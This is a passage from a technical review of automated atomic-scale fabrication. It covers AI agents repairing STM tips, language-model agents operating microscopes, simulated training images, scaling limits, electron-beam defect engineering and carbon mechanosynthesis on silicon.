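The tip had a double apex at the start of the 71-minute run and could not resolve the crystal's atoms. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, shook the tip at a tenth of the speed it had learned. When a scan showed something rising towards the tip, the agent withdrew the tip. It later moved to a new area after finding debris where it expected a clean surface. A score for how clearly the atomic pattern stood out in the images rose from 21 to 295.

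Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 controlled the agent in the 116-minute run and used two identical 5-volt pulses, each lasting a millisecond. The first left the tip with several apexes, and the second sharpened it. The program had to check each result before deciding whether to continue, so a fixed sequence of repairs would not have been enough.

Most of the failures began with a fault the agent had not encountered before. When the motor jammed, the agent assumed that the tip had landed on the glue around the crystal and ordered longer moves. The motor stayed jammed even after the operator raised its voltage, and commands for 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. When the tip was bent, the agent detected current spikes over smooth areas and attributed them to a second apex. It never identified the bend, but it may not have had enough evidence to do so, and the human operator could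 not get a good image with that tip either.

When no clean surface was available, the agent spent 222 minutes before proposing that someone replace or reshape the tip. The tip may already have been close to good, because once the operator turned the sample by 120 degrees, the agent needed only one mild shake to finish.

These results are encouraging, but only two runs succeeded without any human messages after the start. A human expert confirmed both by examining the images. Cheng and colleagues did not test the tips by moving molecules, and Barker and Sweetman's results suggest that many tips with good images would fail a test of their spectra. One of the two finished tips was also sensitive to magnetism, a property no one had requested, which would help in some experiments and interfere with others.

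### Language models on other instruments

In *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide only what to measure and left the exact locations to ordinary algorithms. Their microscope applies a voltage through a tip that touches the surface and measures how the material flexes. The researchers asked the system to investigate how regions of different electrical polarisation in a ceramic affect how the polarisation switches.

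The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used 14 of the 25 decisions it was allowed and took 13 measurements, 11 of which were good, before stopping on its own. It raised the voltage range twice after incomplete results, then kept it fixed so that the remaining measurements would be comparable.

The agent also noticed that it could not separate the influence of low polarisation scores from that of nearby boundaries between regions, because the low-scoring places were also close to boundaries. It tried three times to find a low-scoring place away from a boundary, but the researchers' later analysis found that the image contained none. The agent correctly recorded the missing comparison as a limitation, but only after using almost a quarter of its measurements on the search.

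The division of work resembles Oak Ridge's, where standard software handles the matching and plans the routes. A language model could supervise the Oak Ridge agent, monitoring it for a drop in its success rate and deciding when to stop for a repair, without choosing the bias or speed of any pull.

*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) describes much more extensive tests of language-model agents, on an X-ray microscope made by Zeiss, where Johnson and Abshire both work. They ran 53 tests with 105 versions of the agent, 1,949 runs in total. Almost every working version passed many of the simple tests, such as moving one part of the instrument, but most versions failed several of the long workflows. Splitting the job among two or three agents gave no consistent benefit and generally used more time and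 text.

They also tried to predict which versions would do well. Their best statistical model scored 0.78 for new versions on familiar tests and 0.55 for unfamiliar tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A laboratory choosing an agent to build lattices therefore cannot safely rely on scores from other microscope tasks and would have to test the agent on lattices.

In successful runs on the real instrument, the selected agent centred a plastic sample, chose the exposure, took a three-dimensional scan and counted the defects. Counting was the least reliable step, because the agent had to write new analysis code each time. Moving the instrument was more reliable, since calibrated tools did the calculations. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so newer models may do better on the long workflows.

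Cheng and colleagues describe similar difficulties in two other 2026 experiments. An agent working with trapped ions needed a person to tell it that an unsuccessful approach was not worth continuing. Another, which operated a quantum sensor made from defects in diamond, missed how a small calibration error affected a later measurement. An agent at an X-ray facility did better, finding and correcting an unexpected motor offset.

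Speed is another limit. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025) had a ChatGPT agent write and correct its own code until it could measure how a light detector's current changed with voltage. They concluded that the models of the time were unsuited to decisions needed in under a second. This would matter little at Oak Ridge, where the microscope's control electronics handle the fast feedback and a new decision about a molecule comes only every minute or two.

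### Learning to read images from simulations

People also have to label training images by hand, and each new molecule requires more labelling. He and colleagues instead generate the images with software that predicts what a starting molecule may turn into on the surface, scatters the products over a virtual surface and draws each atom as a sphere. A second network then gives the drawings the texture of real STM images.

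The second network learned that texture from about 660 real images of other molecules, so the method still needs real data. The main detector scored about 0.8 after 20 minutes and 0.85 within an hour. He and colleagues estimate that producing training images from detailed electronic calculations would take more than 200 hours. Training on those images also gave a lower score, near 0.6 compared with nearly 0.8 for the spheres. The researchers suggest that the simpler drawings were easier to vary.

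The number of predicted products affected the detector's score even more. It scored above 0.8 when it had 15 or 23 likely products to recognise, but zero when the software listed every conceivable product, more than 5,000 in total.

He and colleagues tested the detector on only ten hand-labelled real images. One version found 86 percent of the molecules, and 92 percent of its detections were correct. At that rate, it would miss about five molecules in an image of 37, which is too many for a program that has to track every one. CO molecules should be much easier to find.

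An earlier failure shows why real test images are essential. Wang and colleagues had too few good spectra to train a neural network, so they made 1,000 artificial ones by mixing real ones. More than 97 percent of the test spectra the resulting networks approved were good, but the test set also contained artificial spectra. The networks recognised only 20 of 90 real good spectra, apparently because they had learned to detect the mixing.

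Oak Ridge is also developing simulated training data for atomic force microscopes, which scan a surface with a fine probe. AZoM's *Transforming Atomic Force Microscopy With Autonomous AI Driven Imaging Tools* (2026) describes SimuScan, which produces labelled artificial images with realistic drift, noise, contamination and tip effects. The team tested the trained models on real images.

### Putting the parts together

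None of these experiments combined automatic tip repair with building a structure molecule by molecule. The bond-breaking system in *Precise large-scale chemical transformations on surfaces* comes closest. While it searches for a molecule to work on, it repairs its tip in areas near the edge of the tip's range, and it presses the tip deeper into the surface if several searches fail. Once it finds a molecule, it makes no more repairs until it has finished working on that molecule.

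Its designers did this because a repair can shift the microscope's coordinates, and the repaired tip may still be bad enough to damage the molecule. They also found that gentle work on a molecule sometimes improved the tip. Waiting is reasonable for one molecule, but a lattice that takes 25 hours to build will probably require tip repairs before it is finished.

The builder would then have to find its lattice again. Kolev and colleagues warn that after the tip moves a long way, the same coordinates no longer mark the same place, because the ceramics that move the tip do not return exactly to their earlier length. This error is manageable over shorter distances. In the 116-minute run, the Boston College agent applied its pulses 216 nanometres from the area it was imaging and returned to the same area each time. That distance is ample to protect a lattice about nine nanometres across.

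The half-built lattice could serve as a landmark, but the Oak Ridge software would need a new step to use it, because its drift correction ignores unusually large shifts.

The learning agent might also need retraining for the repaired apex, as Kolev and colleagues point out for agents that move atoms. Retraining would be less necessary if the repair program always produced a similar apex, so the program should test how the tip moves a few spare molecules before returning it to the lattice.

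The software to coordinate these steps is less of an obstacle. Sullivan and colleagues designed their framework so that one program can interrupt an experiment when the tip changes, hand control to a repair program and then resume the experiment. They present this as an example of what the framework allows, but tested only the drift correction.

Alonso Perez and colleagues treat controlling the tip's apex and correcting mistakes in the structure as open problems for the next decade. Cheng and colleagues say the instrument itself also needs work. Their agent could not rotate the sample because the holder had no motor, and it could not detect that the tip was bent. They recommend building microscopes with more sensors and controls that software can use.

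## How far the method could scale

The laboratory's announcement, as published by AZoNano, links the 37-molecule lattice to high-speed electronics, advanced memory devices and topological qubits. People on social media went further and discussed replicators, machines that could assemble almost any object from atoms. Building speed hardly matters for a first qubit, which might need a hundred atoms, but it rules out replicators, because a one-gram object has more than 10²² atoms.

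### Forty minutes per molecule

The 25-hour run averaged about 40 minutes per molecule. At that rate, one tip would take about four weeks to place 1,000 molecules and about 76 years to place a million. The total time is

time = *N* × *r* × *t* / *k*

where *N* is the number of molecules, *r* the iterations each one needs, *t* the time per iteration and *k* the number of tips. In the Oak Ridge run, *r* was about 24, *t* about 100 seconds and *k* was 1.

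| Change from the Oak Ridge run | 1,000 molecules | 1,000,000 molecules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 76 years |
| 10 seconds per iteration | 2.8 days | 7.6 years |
| 3 iterations per molecule | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |
| Both | 8 hours | 1 year |
| Both, with 100 tips | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |

The first two improvements are plausible, because the Delft machine placed a vacancy about every nine seconds and the Aalto agent averaged three moves per episode in training. Pulling the molecules faster would save little, since a 5-nanometre pull takes at most ten of the 100 seconds, so most of the saving would have to come from scanning less.

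Scanning would also become slower as the lattice grew. A million molecules spaced 6*a* apart would fill a square 1.4 micrometres on a side, about 27,000 times the area of the present lattice. If a scan now takes 40 seconds, scanning the larger area at the same resolution would take 12 days, so the software would have to image only the area around the molecule it was moving. It would also have to divide the matching problem into blocks, as at Delft, because a full table of distances would have a trillion entries.

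The copper sets another limit, because no crystal is cut perfectly along its atomic planes and the surface therefore has steps one atom high. If the cut is off by 0.1 degrees, a step occurs about every 120 nanometres, and a lattice 1.4 micrometres wide would cross about a dozen. The length scale would also have to be accurate to about 0.02 percent to keep the outermost targets within half a copper spacing of the right atom. The software could avoid the need for this accuracy by measuring each target from molecules already in place.

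Using more tips would save the most time, but each would need its own height control and a good apex. Placing a million molecules in a week at the present rate would take about 4,000 tips. Even if each tip needed conditioning only once every 25 hours, a tip somewhere in the array would need it every 23 seconds. Automatic tip repair would therefore have to be developed before any large array.

### Cold, vacuum and copper

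A finished lattice can't leave the microscope. To reach the next copper atom, a CO molecule has to cross an energy barrier, and the number of hops per second is roughly

rate = *f* · e^(−*E*/*k*_B*T*)

where *f* is about 10¹² attempts per second, *E* is the height of the barrier, *T* is the temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. With an illustrative barrier of 0.1 eV, the formula gives:

| Temperature | Average time before one molecule hops |
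|---|---|
| 20 kelvin | 500,000 years |
| 30 kelvin | 17 hours |
| 77 kelvin (liquid nitrogen) | A few millionths of a second |

At 30 kelvin, one of the 37 molecules would hop about every half hour, more often than the machine placed one. A different barrier to hopping would shift these temperatures somewhat, but the experiment's 9.7 kelvin would still be safely cold, and room temperature would still be too warm because the CO would leave the copper altogether.

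The vacuum matters just as much. Narasimha and colleagues let in CO at 10⁻⁸ millibars, a hundred-billionth of atmospheric pressure, for ten seconds. At that pressure, up to about 20 molecules would strike an area the size of the lattice in ten seconds, while in ordinary air as many would strike it in a tenth of a nanosecond.

The copper causes another problem for anyone who wants to attach wires, because almost all the current between them would flow through the metal beneath the lattice. The surface state has about 0.7 electrons per square nanometre, while a single layer of copper atoms has about 18 conduction electrons in the same area, and a crystal one millimetre thick has nearly five million layers. The lattice would therefore have no noticeable effect on the current.

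### Electronics, memory and qubits

The best argument that the method could be used to make electronics comes from silicon. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers use an STM to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. Molecules from a gas then react at the exposed places and supply atoms that change silicon's conductivity. This silicon technique has produced single-atom transistors, quantum gates and quantum simulators, so STM work can lead to real devices. A learning program might help with silicon too, but it would need new training.

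CO on copper is a poor starting point for such devices because the metal carries current and the lattice slows the electrons. The measured spectra imply a speed of about 340 kilometres per second near the Dirac point, compared with about 650 in the surface state of bare copper. The announcement's mention of high-speed electronics therefore makes sense only as a hope for other materials.

The method is attractive for memory because it could store data densely. If each site in a 6*a* lattice stored one bit, as a molecule or a gap, a square centimetre would hold about 6 terabytes. But writing one kilobyte, with molecules at half of its 8,000 sites, would take 111 days at the Oak Ridge rate. The Delft machine wrote a kilobyte in less than a day without machine learning, and even its memory was only a laboratory demonstration.

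Of the proposed applications, topological qubits depend least on building speed. A 100-atom structure would need precise placement, but at 40 minutes per atom it would take under three days. The materials are a bigger obstacle than speed. Narasimha and colleagues suggest placing magnetic atoms on niobium, which becomes superconducting only below about 9.3 kelvin, slightly colder than their experiment. Many STMs run at 4 kelvin, so the temperature is easy to fix. It would be much harder to show that the finished structure stores information in topological states and then to control those states, and building faster would not help with either.

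### Moving atoms inside a crystal

In May 2026, Julian Klein and Frances Ross of MIT, with colleagues at Oak Ridge and elsewhere, reported a far faster way to rearrange atoms. They moved chromium atoms inside a crystal of chromium sulfur bromide, a layered magnetic semiconductor. They made more than 40,000 defects in about 40 minutes, in a volume of 150 by 100 by 13 nanometres, according to *Defect engineering in a Crystal Lattice* (2026), a summary on the website of Questaal, the co-authors' theory software. The Oak Ridge STM placed an average of one molecule in the same time.

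The instrument is a scanning transmission electron microscope, which sends a narrow beam of electrons through a thin sample. Aiming is difficult because the electrons that form an ordinary image can also damage the target. *Quantitative Electron Beam‐Single Atom Interactions Enabled by Sub‐20‐pm Precision Targeting*, a 2025 paper, describes a solution called atomic lock-on. The beam traces a sparse ring about 1 nanometre in radius around the target, and the software uses the known crystal structure to calculate where the atoms are. The software can then aim the beam to within 20 picometres, less than a tenth of the spacing between copper atoms, without exposing the target first.

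The beam next sweeps back and forth along a chosen crystal direction. This pushes a chromium atom into a neighbouring empty space and leaves a vacancy. The sweep's direction determines which space the atom enters, and the team made ten kinds of defect this way. When one atom moves, atoms in the layers above and below also shift, so the change spreads through the crystal.

This spreading explains much of the speed. The beam spends about a second at each location, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms*, so in forty minutes it can visit about 2,400 locations and make about 17 defects at each. The crystal's layers are roughly 0.8 nanometres apart, so 13 nanometres contains about 16 layers, which is consistent with one defect per layer. The researchers choose where each column of defects goes, but they have not shown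 that they can draw a different pattern in each layer. The beam is about 2,400 times as fast as the Oak Ridge STM if columns are counted instead of defects, down from 40,000 times.

The defects form at room temperature and remain stable in air because the surrounding crystal protects them. Questaal projects millions of defects in a day, which is reasonable if the microscope can sustain its pace, as that would produce 1.4 million in 24 hours.

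The method depends heavily on the material. In calculations, the chromium atom keeps one of its four bonds to sulfur as it moves and replaces the other three with bonds to bromine, which makes the move unusually easy. The researchers could steer the atoms with a beam energy of 200 kiloelectronvolts, but at 100 the beam damaged the crystal before the atoms moved in the chosen direction. UCT Prague, a co-author's university, describes the approach as relatively universal and names a silver-chromium compound as another candidate.

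The electronic evidence is also less direct than Oak Ridge's. Electron diffraction confirmed that the defects form a regular pattern, but the electronic states come from calculations. The Oak Ridge team measured the electrons in its lattice, although that lattice was far smaller.

Ludwig Bartels, an STM expert at the University of California, Riverside, said in Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* that the work is "definitely above the scale" of what an STM could do. He does not expect anyone to make computer chips this way. A chip has billions of transistors, so making even a million defects a day would be slow for manufacturing.

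### Bonding carbon to silicon

Another line of work, mechanosynthesis, also supports the replicator idea. It makes chemical bonds by bringing the reacting parts together in chosen positions, without using heat, light or current to drive the reaction. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* connects recent experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, with more than two decades of theory by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who also co-authored the experimental papers.

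The company's inverted-mode STM avoids the usual uncertainty about the tip. Its probe ends in a flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres across, and tall molecules standing on the sample below serve as the sharp points. Each molecule images the atoms at the end of the probe as the probe passes over it. The researchers build on the probe itself. If one molecule stops working, they can move to another and return to the same place, in effect changing tips without a repair. In their first test, Barrera and colleagues removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts.

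In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same instrument to add atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the probe's silicon surface with voltage pulses, which left two reactive sites. They then removed the protective iodine atom from a molecule that carried a pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage at zero, they brought the two surfaces together, going 50 picometres further on each attempt until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the surfaces apart, the pair separated from the molecule and stayed on the silicon.

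In the experiment, the carbon–germanium bond usually broke and the carbon–silicon bond held, as intended. The reason is not obvious, because the calculated bond strengths, 5.20 eV for carbon–germanium and 5.14 eV for carbon–silicon, slightly favour the opposite outcome.

The team then attached more carbon to pairs already on the surface and made two four-atom chains side by side:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
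|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, the whole sequence succeeds on the first try about 70 percent of the time. Preparing the surface matters a great deal. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the same kind of transfer gave a wide range of products on bare silicon without prepared sites.

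The largest pattern that Cowie and colleagues made was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. Strong bonds should let such structures survive at higher temperatures than CO on copper, but the team tested them only at low temperature. The paper doesn't report a building speed.

These experiments are the best evidence for a replicator because a machine that can choose where an atom goes and how it bonds could, in principle, build larger objects by repeating the process. The CO system only slides whole molecules along a surface, without bonding them together, so a larger version would produce only a larger flat pattern.

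Even mechanosynthesis is a very long way from a replicator. At a 93 percent success rate, a structure of 100 pairs would have no errors about once in 1,400 attempts. A structure of a million pairs would need a failure rate below one in a million to have an even chance of being perfect. A misplaced CO molecule is easy to drag back, but carbon bonded in the wrong place may be difficult to remove.

The number of atoms is a worse problem. One microgram of carbon has about 5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, so even at the electron beam's rate of 17 atoms per second, building that much would take 95 million years. Supporters of molecular manufacturing propose that machines build more machines, so that one would become about a million after 20 doublings. But nobody in these experiments built a machine or any part of one, and the molecules used as tools came from ordinary chemistry.

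| | Oak Ridge STM | Electron beam | Inverted-mode STM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One molecule in about 40 minutes | Over 40,000 defects in about 40 minutes | Not reported |
| Temperature during building | 9.7 kelvin | Room temperature | 4 kelvin |
| Precision | Up to one copper spacing of error allowed in the first unit cell | Beam within 20 picometres of its target | Intended product in 84 to 97% of attempts |
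| How long the product lasts | Only in the cold and in vacuum | Stable in air at room temperature | Days to weeks at 4 kelvin |
| Electronic properties | Measured | Mostly calculated | Not the aim |

According to *Defects and defect-mediated engineering of two-dimensional materials*, a 2026 review, researchers can already achieve precision, uniformity and scale separately, but combining them is difficult. The electron beam comes closest to combining all three, though only for defects that a suitable crystal allows.

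### A model that physicists can rearrange

The CO lattice is useful now as a model for studying electrons. Working in cold and vacuum adds little difficulty for this purpose, because the STM measurements require both anyway. The CO molecules' weak binding to the copper even helps, because it lets physicists change the pattern between measurements.

Narasimha and colleagues suggest using spectra from such lattices to work out how strongly the electrons interact, and then checking theories of many interacting particles against the results. This would be valuable because the positions of the molecules are known, whereas hidden defects in a natural crystal complicate the comparison.

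Scaling to even a few hundred molecules would make a real difference for this work. A lattice of 182 molecules, about the size at which Hammar and colleagues expect graphene's V-shaped spectrum to appear, would take about five days at the Oak Ridge rate, or 15 hours if each molecule needed only three iterations. At the faster rate, a group could build and measure a new pattern every day or two, and compare several spacings with theory in a couple of weeks.
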